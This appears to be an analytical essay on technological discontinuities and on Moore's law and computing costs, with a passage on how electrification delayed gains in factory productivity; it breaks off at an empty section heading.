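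Several of the recorded jumps resulted as much from an unusual decision as from an invention. Grace could find little reason for the *Great Eastern* except that its designer, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, ran at a loss for years and never filled its holds. On many measures, nobody built a larger ship for another forty years. The Paris Gun could shell Paris from 75 miles away, but it had a small payload and was only accurate enough to hit a city. Grace suggests that a gun like this may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. Korzekwa makes the same point about many ship and building records, which seem to have needed only someone with the means and the desire to set them.

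The size of a jump also depends on the measure. Nuño Sempere, who independently investigated some of the same cases, looked at the *Great Eastern*'s length. The ship was 211 metres long, not quite twice the length of earlier ships, and *Discontinuous Progress* puts the jump at about 40 years, a tenth of AI Impacts' figure. The two results are compatible because a ship's weight grows roughly with the cube of its length, so a ship 1.75 times as long would weigh about five times as much.

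### One event, several trends

Three of the ten events produced large, robust jumps in more than one trend. The pyramid broke three versions of the height record, the *Great Eastern* broke records for both cargo capacity and weight, and the 1919 flight broke the passenger and payload records. In each case the trends are closely related. In the whole collection, 18 of the 63 events moved more than one trend, and each did so within a single area (ship size, structure height or speed across the Atlantic).

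Four of the ten events come from the three Atlantic trends, for passengers, military payloads and messages of 140 characters. These trends need particular caution because they began as one record that later split twice. Ships held the record in all three until 1858, when the telegraph took over messages. Passengers and payloads continued to share a record until the first intercontinental missile in 1957, so all five earlier discontinuities in the payload trend are also in the passenger trend.

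The 1858 jump appears only if the trend measures short messages rather than long letters. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship, which took about nine days, was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words.

A few connections exist between areas. The *Great Eastern* laid the second telegraph cable, so one of the ten events helped bring about another. Grace doubts the ship was strictly necessary, since other ships had laid the first cable, although the second was about twice as heavy.

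Iron and steel are a better candidate for an enabling technology with effects in several areas. Brunel built the *Great Eastern* during the change from wooden to metal ships, and the iron-hulled warship HMS *Warrior* caused a smaller robust jump in 1860. The Eiffel Tower, also made of iron, caused a jump in structure height in 1889, and the steel George Washington Bridge caused another jump in 1931. Metal construction contributed to clear jumps in ships, towers and bridges over 73 years, which looks like a staggered spread, though metal was only part of the cause. The bridge also depended on a theory that long decks did not need to be as stiff as engineers had assumed. Its deck was about 350 times as long as it was thick, when a ratio of 60 was typical.

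The Manhattan Project came closest to producing simultaneous jumps in unrelated measures. Its argon flash broke the record for light intensity in 1943, and its bombs broke the record for explosive power per weight in 1945. But the argon jump is not robust, and nuclear fission did not cause both jumps, since the flash used an ordinary chemical explosive. Their common cause was the project itself, which cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and needed several kinds of new tools.

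### Jets and rockets

Jet and rocket propulsion is the best candidate for a cluster of jumps that share an enabling invention. Both engines push a vehicle forward by throwing hot gas backward. A jet engine burns its fuel with outside air, while a rocket carries its own oxidizer, so it can leave the atmosphere.

| Year | Vehicle | Engine | Trend | Jump in years | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
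| 1942 | V-2 | Rocket | Altitude | 120 | No |
| 1944 | V-2 | Rocket | Altitude | 11 | No |
| 1956 | Fairey Delta 2 | Jet | Airspeed | 19 | Yes |
| 1957 | R-7 missile | Rocket | Payload speed across the Atlantic | About 500 | Yes |
| 1957 | Metal pellets | Rocket and explosive charge | Altitude | 35 | Yes |
| Mid-1960s | Jet cars | Jet | Land speed | 12 and 13 | No |
| 1973 | Concorde | Jet | Passenger speed across the Atlantic | 19 | No |
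| 1974 | SR-71 | Jet | Passenger speed across the Atlantic | 21 | No |

The three robust jumps all happened in 1956 and 1957, in three trends less closely related than the Atlantic ones. Their dates alone would pass the test for a synchronized jump. The clustering is probably not pure chance. AI Impacts found nine events with robust jumps since 1900, and if nine events occurred at random over 110 years, three of them would fall within two years of one another less than one time in ten.

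However, the three jumps do not share an engine. The Fairey Delta 2 was a British research aircraft with a triangular wing and a Rolls-Royce jet engine. According to the RAF Museum's *Fairey Delta 2*, the government commissioned it because Britain had fallen far behind in supersonic design. The R-7 was a Soviet missile. A shaped explosive charge fired the pellets, which were about a centimetre across, from a rocket, and they apparently went into orbit around the Sun. Competition between governments explains the timing of at least the first two jumps as well as any invention does. Military demand is also common among the other robust jumps since 1900, which include the Paris Gun, nuclear weapons and an Atlantic flight in a converted bomber.

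Rockets first broke the altitude record in October 1942, when a German V-2 reached 85 kilometres, twice the height of the Paris Gun's shells. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in altitude* (2018) reports that the German army became interested in rockets partly because the Treaty of Versailles had banned the gun. Rockets did not affect the speed of a payload across the Atlantic until 1957, fifteen years after the V-2's first record. If only robust jumps count, the gap shrinks to two months, from the missile in August 1957 to the pellets in October. But the V-2's first jump fails to qualify mainly because the Paris Gun had recently disturbed the trend, which is a poor reason to leave out a rocket that doubled the record.

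Jet-powered vehicles produced jumps in the airspeed record in 1956, the land speed record in the mid-1960s and passenger speed across the Atlantic in 1973, but the arrival of jets did not clearly cause the jump in any of these trends. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* finds only one discontinuity between 1903 and 1976, when the Fairey Delta 2 raised the record from 822 to 1,132 miles per hour. No propeller aircraft could have come near the old record, so jets had entered that trend earlier without a discontinuity. The first jet car to set a land speed record, in 1963, was also in line with the earlier trend. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records* finds jumps only with later vehicles, and only if the analyst divides the series into several trends.

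The date for passenger travel may be late partly because airlines seem to have cared less about the record than shipping companies, which had competed openly for the fastest Atlantic crossing. In 1979 an aircraft of a 1965 design made the fastest subsonic crossing by an airliner, and AI Impacts suggests that someone could have set that record years earlier. The gap between two records can therefore overstate how long a technology took to become capable of the later one.

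### Why ocean crossings jump

The 1919 jump was large because aircraft speed counted only once aircraft had the range to cross the ocean. Missiles faced a stricter version of the same condition. Once its engines stop, a ballistic missile coasts like a thrown stone, so its range depends on its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, a missile that leaves the ground at the best angle, 45 degrees, needs a horizontal speed of

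v = √(gR / 2)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the distance. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 2,600 kilometres, this gives roughly 7,000 knots. The payload record at the time was 288 knots, set by a propeller airliner in 1945. A missile therefore had to be about 24 times faster than the record to reach the other side at all.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the R-7 travelled at about 10,000 knots, though it could have been as slow as 5,000. At either speed, the jump would be at least 100 years. It would be smaller only if the missile had travelled at less than 2,314 knots, and at that speed it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

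People who watch the right trend can foresee a jump of this kind. Grace points out that anyone following the speed of rockets could have seen it rising faster than the speed of aircraft, and forecast a sudden change once rockets had enough range. The jump was also not inevitable, because if rockets had improved only as fast as aircraft, aircraft might have reached similar speeds by the time rockets had that range.

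The R-7 probably set an altitude record too, but without a discontinuity, because rockets had been climbing higher every few years since the V-2. The missile was about 500 years ahead of trend on the Atlantic record but roughly on trend for altitude. Its effect on the Atlantic record depended on a threshold that the altitude record didn't have.

The altitude series also shows how much the size of a jump, measured in years, depends on the earlier trend. The Paris Gun raised the record about 2.5 times, from 17 to 42 kilometres, and counts as 227 years early. The pellets raised it more than 600 times, to about 864,000 kilometres after a day, but count as only 35 years early because rockets had already made the trend steep.

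### Jumps and lasting changes in growth

Some of these events began a period of faster progress. Grace counted 15 trends with at least one fairly sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. Airspeed records, for example, rose by an average of 16 miles per hour a year before the Fairey Delta 2 and by 129 a year from then to 1965. Grace calls the count a quick observation and warns that it may be slightly off.

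AI Impacts' method probably contributes to this pattern. Suppose airspeed switches from the old rate of increase to the new one without an initial leap. A record set t years later brings 129t miles per hour of progress, or about 8t years' worth at the old rate. Subtracting the t years that passed leaves a discontinuity of about 7t years, so a gap of less than 18 months between records would be enough for a ten-year jump. Grace's finding is still a useful warning that fast progress may follow a jump, but it doesn't show that a sudden leap causes faster growth.

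The changes in growth rate also came at different times in different areas. Book production in Western Europe went from doubling every 104 years to doubling every 43 soon after the printing press appeared. The growth rate changed in 1956 for airspeed, in about 1964 for land speed and in 1987 for superconductors. Jets affected both airspeed and land speed, but those two trends changed about eight years apart.

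Korzekwa gives examples of progress accelerating as one invention replaced another. The average speed of Atlantic crossings took roughly 300 years to double with sailing ships and about 50 years with steamships, then doubled twice in less than 40 years with aircraft. This example involves three successive technologies improving one measure, so it provides little evidence of how quickly a single technology improves many measures.

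### What the collection leaves out

AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it studied, but it chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so that figure is at most an upper limit for technology in general. AI Impacts had not finished examining about fifty suggested cases, and it dropped others for lack of data.

The way measures were selected is a bigger problem for the question of shared inventions. The researchers usually began with one suspected jump and looked for measures close to it, which is a reasonable way to find jumps but a poor way to find one invention's effects in distant fields. They also avoided adding measures nearly identical to ones already known to jump. The absence of any event with discontinuities in two areas is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

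AI Impacts chose none of the trends in its collection to test the effect of the transistor. The collection does include chess programs, image recognition and telecommunications, which all came to rely on transistors and had no discontinuity of ten years. A proper test would follow measures such as the weight of hearing aids, the price of portable radios, the capacity of telephone exchanges and the reliability of computers through the 1950s.

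Penicillin shows how a single measure can miss an invention's value. AI Impacts examined its effect on syphilis in the United States and found no discontinuity in cases or deaths. Deaths fell fastest slightly before doctors could have used penicillin widely. Among patients who completed treatment, penicillin does not seem to have been much more effective than the previous treatment, but it was far less unpleasant, so more people probably got treated. AI Impacts did not look at penicillin's effects on other infections.

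The discontinuities also come mostly from one type of measure. Sixteen of the 38 trends track a feature of a product, such as a ship's size or a tower's height, and these contain 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Six trends measure something closer to a product's purpose, such as how much cotton a worker can clean in a day, and these contain only two discontinuities, neither of them large. An invention could therefore make many products much more useful without appearing often in a collection like this.

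Finally, robustness was a matter of judgement. The Pyramid of Djoser qualifies even though the trend before it consists of two heights, 5 and 13 metres, thousands of years apart. The *Great Eastern* qualifies if ship size was growing by a steady percentage, but naval ships of the period fit an accelerating curve better, and on that curve the jump shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13. Grace thought further checking might change one or two of the ten events, and would have been surprised if the list gained or lost more than three. In a 2022 essay, Korzekwa looked for patterns in many of the same cases but did not recalculate the jumps.

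### A survey with a different selection

Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list compiled without jumps in mind. *A prior for technological discontinuities* covers 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology. Sempere read about each one and judged whether its progress had included a discontinuity. Nineteen had one, 13 might have, and 18 probably did not. Sempere rated 12 of the definite or possible cases as big, which is 24% of the list.

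Sempere's method covers technologies without good data, but it relies on one person's impressions, mostly from Wikipedia articles. Sempere suspected that an interest in discontinuities might have led to too many positive answers. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the two projects shared eight technologies. Sempere had rated seven of those as plausibly big, and AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. If the same proportion held for all 12 big cases, about five of the 50 technologies (10%) would have a large, robust jump. Sempere's own guess was four (8%). Both figures are well below AI Impacts' 32%, as one would expect if AI Impacts had succeeded in choosing trends unusually prone to jumps.

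The 12 big cases include printing, petroleum, aluminium, radar, nuclear weapons and a method for copying DNA, and date from the fifteenth century to the twentieth. Few of them share an invention, though rockets and spaceflight do. Radar, nuclear weapons and the V-2 all advanced during the Second World War. Sempere attributes radar's rapid progress to massive state funding of several efforts at once.

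In the survey, Sempere thought that radio had a big discontinuity in price when transistors replaced vacuum tubes, that hearing aids probably had none, and that the transistor itself might have had one with the MOSFET, a later type that engineers could make much smaller. If those judgements are right, the transistor caused a jump in radio but not in hearing aids, which adopted it earlier. The claim about radio is doubtful, though, because transistors still cost more than tubes in 1959 and transistor radios became cheap only gradually.

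## Moore's law and the many trends it drove

Computing is the best candidate for a shared driver of many performance trends, because weather forecasters, oil companies and chess programmers have all bought computing power for decades as its price steadily fell.

### What Moore forecast

In 1965 Gordon Moore was head of research at Fairchild Semiconductor, which had developed the planar process. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) explained that putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of the silicon and the package over more of them, but also makes the chip more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it. At any given time, then, some number of components gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at about 50 in 1965 and noted that it had been doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach 1,000 by 1970, with each component costing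 a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 by 1975.

Moore's law was originally about the number of components per chip at which each component cost least. Moore gave no figure for the speed of computers, but he expected chips to have many uses, including home computers, automatic controls for cars and portable communication equipment. He wrote that an electronic wristwatch needed only a display to be feasible.

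Ten years later, the number of components per chip had grown as forecast. Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the 65,000-fold increase since the first planar transistor of 1959 into three factors. Larger chips had contributed a factor of about 20 and finer lines about 32. The remaining factor of 100 came from cleverer design, which packed components closer together. Moore thought designers could gain at most another factor of four this way, so he predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. This is roughly consistent with the earlier gains from larger chips and finer lines, which together had multiplied the number of components by 640 in 16 years, a doubling every 1.7 years.

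Koomey, Berard and colleagues (2011), in *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, found that the number of transistors on a microprocessor doubled about every 1.8 years between 1971 and 2006. They also point out that Moore never said computer performance doubles every 18 months, though many people quote his law that way.

### Why cost, speed and energy use improved together

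In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor κ. According to the National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), κ was typically 1.4 for each new generation of chips. Twice as many transistors (κ²) fit in the same area, and each switches 1.4 times as fast. The energy of each switching event is proportional to the capacitance, which falls by a factor of κ, times the square of the voltage, which falls by a factor of κ², so each event uses about 36% (1/κ³) as much energy as before.

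The heat from a given area of chip is the energy per switch, multiplied by the switching speed and the number of transistors:

(1/κ³) × κ × κ² = 1

A new chip could do almost three times as much switching as the old one without running hotter or costing more. Cost, speed and energy use improved together because they all depended on making transistors smaller.

Leakage weakened the link. A switched-off transistor still lets a little current through, and this leakage grows about tenfold for every 100-millivolt cut in the voltage at which the transistor turns on. When that voltage was about 800 millivolts, leakage was negligible. By the early 2000s it had become a noticeable part of a chip's power use, so engineers largely stopped lowering voltages. Energy per switch then fell by only a factor of κ with each generation, and a full chip running at full speed would have used twice as much power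 as its predecessor, while air cooling can handle only about 130 watts.

The speed of a single processor grew by more than 50% a year for 16 years, then much more slowly. Manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helps only when programmers can divide the work among those processors.

Other trends in computing changed pace more than ten years apart, even though they had the same driver. Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, found that the doubling time for energy efficiency at full load lengthened to 2.6 years after 2000. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that the cost of computation kept falling at its long-run rate until the mid-2010s.

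### The cost of computation since 1850

The cost of computation was falling quickly long before Moore's article. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) collected the prices and speeds of 253 devices and compared them with arithmetic by hand. He defined one unit of computing power as the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. Adjusted for inflation, the cost of a unit fell by a factor of about seven trillion between 1850 and 2006.

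Almost all of that fall came after the Second World War. Mechanical calculators had improved so slowly that in 1946 a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in four contests out of five. Nordhaus dates the start of the rapid decline to about 1944, when relays and vacuum tubes were replacing gears. The first working transistor came in 1947, so it sustained a decline that other devices had started. The table converts Nordhaus's logarithmic rates into ordinary yearly percentages.

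| Period | Yearly fall in cost | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1850–1945 | 0.6% | over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years |

The cost fell in every decade after 1945, but the pace varied considerably. The decline did not speed up when computer makers switched to transistors around 1960, or in the decade after Moore's article. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s. Some of the variation may come from changes in how he measured performance, because he had to switch from addition times to formulas and then to benchmark programs as computers took on new tasks.

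Energy efficiency followed a similar path. Koomey and colleagues found that the number of computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. The switch to transistors is easier to see in this series. Between 1959 and 1961, when tube and transistor computers were both being introduced, the most efficient machines did about 100 times as much computing per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. But efficiency had already been doubling every 1.35 years in the tube era, so even a hundredfold jump would have equaled only nine years of progress at that rate, just short of the ten that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity.

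The cost and energy series resemble each other partly because they share data. Koomey and colleagues took most of their performance figures from Nordhaus, so an error in a computer's recorded speed would shift both series in the same direction.

Memory also grew, though less smoothly. The median computer in Nordhaus's sample had about 37,000 bits of fast memory in the 1950s and 16 billion in 2000–2006. The figure fell between the 1970s and the 1980s, probably because the sample began to include small personal computers. The price of storage has fallen by more than 99.99%, to about 2 cents a gigabyte, according to HumanProgress' *Vastly cheaper computation*. But hard disks store data magnetically, so much of their progress came from engineers who were not working on transistors.

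### Why progress was mostly smooth

Chip density rose through many separate improvements. Manufacturers could make chips larger only as they learned to reduce flaws in the silicon, while finer lines depended on new photolithography, as Mollick (2006) describes. A hundred improvements of 0.7% each together double performance, and if one fails or arrives a year late, the total hardly changes. Transatlantic flight, by contrast, became possible only once aircraft range passed a single threshold.

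Moore's forecast also steadied the pace. He wanted to encourage customers to design computers around the most advanced chips, and his prediction became self-fulfilling, according to the Computer History Museum's *2015*. Koomey and colleagues cite Mollick's argument that engineers used the law as a benchmark for how fast to innovate. They also quote David Liddle's more cynical view that the law describes the pace at which the most profit passes from computer makers to chip makers. The industry published a shared roadmap, which helped firms plan for the same generation of chips. The roadmap's 2010 update forecast that the doubling time would lengthen to three years after 2013, according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*.

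Steady progress also required growing investment, which came from the feedback between supplier and users that Bresnahan and Trajtenberg modeled. This cycle continued for decades for computer chips, as Thompson and Spanuth describe in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (2019).

### Two rising trends always correlate

If computing power and some other measure both grow smoothly, they will be closely correlated even if neither affects the other. Let x be computing power and y the other measure, with each growing by a constant percentage:

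ln x = a + bt

ln y = c + dt

Solving the first equation for the time t and putting the result into the second gives

ln y = (c − ad/b) + (d/b) ln x

When two quantities each grow at a constant percentage rate, plotting their logarithms against each other gives an exact straight line, so the logarithms are perfectly correlated. Suppose that transistor counts double every two years and that a bakery's sales happen to grow by 5% a year. Each tenfold increase in transistors would then go with a 38% increase in the bakery's sales.

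Departures from the trend are more informative than the trend itself. If computing drives progress in a field, unusually large increases in computing should bring unusually large gains, perhaps after a delay, and fields that use little computing should not show the same pattern. Researchers can get even better evidence from an experiment, by running the same program on the same problems with ten times as much computing and measuring how much the answers improve.

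### Computing's contribution to five fields

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected records of both performance and computing power in five fields. For each field they fitted the line

performance = α + β log₁₀(computing power)

where β is the gain that goes with a tenfold increase in computing. Their estimate of computing's share of progress is R², the fraction of the variation in performance that the line accounts for.

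| Field | Measure | Gain per tenfold increase | Computing's share | Share using changes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating, based on game results | 242 points | 88% | 3% |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 24% |
| Weather | Error in three-day temperature forecasts | 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 37% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure, out of 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 95% |
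| Oil exploration (BP) | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 43 percentage points | 85% | 18% |

The last column comes from a check in an appendix, where Thompson and colleagues repeated the analysis on the changes between successive observations to remove the common upward trend. The fit became much weaker in every field except protein folding, which had only four observations. For forecasts four to seven days ahead, they could not distinguish the effect of computing from chance.

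The check is harsh because it magnifies errors in the data and assumes that more computing helps immediately, although programmers may need years to make good use of a new machine. The low figures therefore don't disprove a causal link, but they suggest that the high shares are due in large part to trends that were rising anyway.

Thompson and colleagues base their case for causation mainly on experiments within the fields. For example, the US weather agency, NOAA, tests whether forecasts improve when its computers run longer than the schedule would allow, and uses the results to justify buying faster machines. Organizations have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on these systems, which they would probably not have done if computing made no difference.

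This is good evidence that computing helps, but it doesn't reliably show how much. In chess, the 88% figure leaves only 12% for everything else, including better software. Yet Thompson and colleagues also cite a test which found that a modern chess program could have reached world champion Garry Kasparov's level on a single 1994 personal computer. Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat Kasparov, examined 200 million positions a second. Better software could apparently have replaced nearly all of that hardware. Because software and hardware improved over the same decades, the share of progress that the fitted line assigns to computing includes much of what programmers achieved.

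Protein folding allows a more direct comparison. The five programs in the main estimate, which include two versions of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, differed in their methods as well as their computing power. Rosetta@home, a project that uses volunteers' computers, ran the same software with more computing power. On the hardest proteins, a tenfold increase in computing power raised the score by about 0.3 points out of 100, according to the fitted coefficients. The appendix text gives 3%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. Either figure is less than half the 6.7 points in the main estimate, so better methods probably account for most of the difference between the five programs.

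The oil estimate is also fragile. Thompson and colleagues dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data and Chevron because its records looked unreliable, which left only BP. They estimate that with a fixed amount of computing, BP's success rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out. BP's computing power grew by 70% a year, which by their figures would have added about 10 points, for a net fall of about 4 points a year. The success rate could not have kept falling at that pace for long.

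### Why exponential computing gave linear gains

In all five fields, computing power had to multiply for performance to rise by a constant amount. In chess, for example, if a player has ten possible moves each turn, looking one turn further ahead means examining ten times as many positions. Looking four turns ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six turns ahead means examining a million.

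Weather models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving the size of the blocks in all three dimensions takes eight times as much computing. The European weather centre reduced the width of its blocks from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 in 2016. A common goal is to use blocks 1 kilometre wide, with more layers and variables, which would take about 2,000 times as much computing power.

If computing power grows by a factor of 10ᵍ each year, the fitted line rises by βg a year. For weather, g is about 0.18, so the fitted improvement is 0.06°F a year, or 2.7°F between 1972 and 2017. The actual error in three-day forecasts fell by about half, from 5.8°F to 3.0°F, which took roughly a hundred-million-fold increase in computing power.

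Computing can grow very rapidly while the measures people care about improve slowly. New uses can still begin abruptly once computing is cheap enough. Oil companies, for example, could not afford to model underground rock in three dimensions until about 1982. Wells succeed about 70% of the time with three-dimensional modelling and 30 to 35% without it.

The thresholds can also be far apart. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a match in 1997, but no program beat a top Go player until AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo used very roughly 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, because chips had become 100 times better and it ran on about 75 times as many processors. Go programs also needed better methods, so cheaper computing does not explain the whole 19-year gap.

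### Which technologies improved fastest

Technologies improve at very different rates, which suggests that cheap computing has not helped them all equally. *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reports that Benson and Magee measured 28 kinds of technology in 2015 and found improvements of between 3% and 65% a year. Performance doubles in about 23 years at 3% a year, and in less than a year and a half at 65%. The fastest were mostly technologies that send, store or process information, such as optical communication. Electric motors and milling machines were among the slowest, even though engineers had been designing them on computers for decades.

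Few technologies have had their improvement rates measured directly, so the MIT researchers also learned to predict rates from patents. Benson and Magee's model, which uses citations and publication dates, accounted for 76% of the variation among the 28 technologies. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, extended this kind of prediction to nearly the whole US patent system and found that most of the fastest-improving technologies were in software. A model fitted to 28 technologies may give inaccurate estimates for technologies unlike them.

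One reason for the gap is that computing is only part of most products. If chips make up a tenth of a machine's cost and their price falls to zero, the machine becomes only 10% cheaper, because its motor, casing and assembly cost the same as before. Computing can improve a product in other ways, such as by controlling a motor more precisely, but it does not make the copper and steel improve as fast as chips.

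### Specialized chips and progress up to 2026

For decades most fields bought similar general-purpose processors, so they all benefited from the same improvements. Thompson and Spanuth (2021) argue that this is ending. As general-purpose processors improve more slowly, fields with enough money and suitable calculations move into a "fast lane" of specialized chips, while the others stay in a "slow lane" of general-purpose ones.

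Whether a specialized chip is worth designing depends on how soon general processors would catch up. Suppose the specialized chip is twice as fast. When general processors were improving by 48% a year, they could match it within 21 months, and its maker had to sell about a million to justify the design. At the 2008–2013 rate of 8% a year, catching up would take nine years, and about 81,000 sales would be enough. Lecture slides from the Computer System Design Lab attribute these rates and sales figures to Thompson and Spanuth.

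Each large buyer that switches to specialized chips also takes away income that would have paid for better general processors, so the cycle that once spread computing can reverse. MIT IDE's *The Decline of Computers as General Purpose Technology* (2021) describes this split as self-reinforcing and predicts that the separate domains will benefit each other less. Slower progress in general processors may matter less if fields can reformulate their problems to suit AI chips, as protein researchers did with AlphaFold.

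The research group Epoch AI estimates that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips grew by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a plausible range of 36% to 66%. Growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, then performance per dollar roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The pace looks much the same over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016, after inflation, but is roughly 200 times as powerful, so it delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar.

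These figures describe theoretical peak performance, and real programs often achieve much less. Google's TPU v6e appears to offer about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, but Epoch AI prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia.

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips is also improving by about 40% a year, doubling roughly every two years, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). The efficiency of the best supercomputers rose from 4.5 to 65 billion calculations per second per watt between late 2013 and 2023, according to *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025). It doubled about every two and a half years, partly because more supercomputers used AI-style processors.

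Better chips explain less than half of the recent growth in AI computing. By November 2026, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If performance per dollar is still rising by about 49% a year, spending on chips must be growing by roughly 70% a year to account for the rest.

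## Electrification, computers and the delay in productivity

Computing became much cheaper in every decade after 1945, but US productivity growth slowed in the late 1960s and stayed slow for about thirty years. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that people could see the computer age "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The economic historian Paul David thought electrification was a precedent. His *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000) recounts how factories bought electric motors for decades before the motors raised productivity much.

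### From one engine to many motors

In most nineteenth-century factories, a single steam engine or water wheel drove every machine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine or wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the power down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

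Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883. At first they replaced only the engine with an electric motor. One motor in the basement of a Connecticut textile mill drove 1,200 looms through the existing shafts and belts. The switch could be profitable if it brought cheap water power from a distance or replaced a small, inefficient steam engine, but work on the factory floor went on much as before.

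In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors for about 40 departments. A firm with this arrangement could switch off a department that had no work, and typically burned 20 to 25% less coal. But fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3% of the cost of production, so even a 25% saving cut total costs by less than 1%.

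The bigger gains came from unit drive, which put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and overhead cranes could move through the space that shafts and belts had filled. Buildings could be lighter and have a single storey because they no longer had to hold up heavy shafting, as Antoine Buteau's *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* explains. In 1901 the engineering professor F. B. Crocker summarized reports from manufacturers who had switched to electricity, which showed that output often rose by 20 or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers.

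Engineers knew about the main benefit by 1901, but Devine concludes that unit drive did not become the most common method until the late 1910s and 1920s. Unit drive needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Toolmakers also had to redesign machines that they had built for belts and pulleys, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Many small firms had no electricity until power companies reached them. The share of factory motor capacity that ran on purchased electricity rose from 36% in 1909 to 57% in 1919.

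### The gain came in the 1920s

The table's figures for US manufacturing come from Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, which took them from earlier studies. Both indexes equal 100 in 1879.

| Year | Electric share of factory power | Output per hour | Yearly growth over the previous decade | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 127 | 2.4% | 78 |
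| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 1.4% | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 1.3% | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 1.1% | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 5.6% | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose from 5% to 53% while growth in output per hour slowed slightly. In the 1920s, factory output rose by 64% with 5% fewer hours of labour and only 8% more capital. Total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, grew in manufacturing by less than 1% a year for over a quarter of a century and then by about 6% a year from 1919 to 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, a version of David and Wright's paper.

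Part of the delay is arithmetic. Suppose a new method cuts unit costs by a fraction s, and converted factories make a share f of all output. Average unit cost is then 1 − sf times its old level, and it falls each year by a proportion of about

s × (yearly rise in f) / (1 − sf)

If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve, f rises fastest when it reaches one half. Because the denominator keeps shrinking, the largest proportional gain comes a little later. David makes the same point and notes that American factories passed 50% adoption around the time productivity surged.

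But the share of horsepower is a poor guide to the share of factories that had converted, because it includes motors that still turned shafts. It also gives extra weight to unit drive, which needed far more motor capacity to do the same work.

### How long old plants last

The switch to unit drive was also slow because few manufacturers would scrap machines and buildings before they wore out or became obsolete. Power companies therefore found it easier to sell unit drive to firms that were building new plants. In 1962, one Maine shoe factory was still using a motor to turn its old shafts.

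Suppose that firms replace 5% of plants each year and that only new plants use the new layout. If they always replace a plant with the old layout, the converted share after t years is 0.05t, which reaches half after 10 years and 90% after 18. If replacement falls on plants at random, some of the new plants get replaced too, and the converted share is

1 − 0.95ᵗ

Adoption reaches half after about 14 years and 90% after 45. The last tenth takes so long because each year's replacements include fewer and fewer old plants.

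Growth speeds up the spread of unit drive. Manufacturing output grew by about 4% a year between 1899 and 1919. If the number of plants had grown equally fast and every new one had used unit drive, half of all plants would have had it within eight years, even if old plants were replaced at random. Slow turnover therefore explains only part of the delay after 1901. For much of that time, new factories must often have used group drive or steam, because suitable machines and cheap power were not yet available everywhere.

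### How much did motors contribute?

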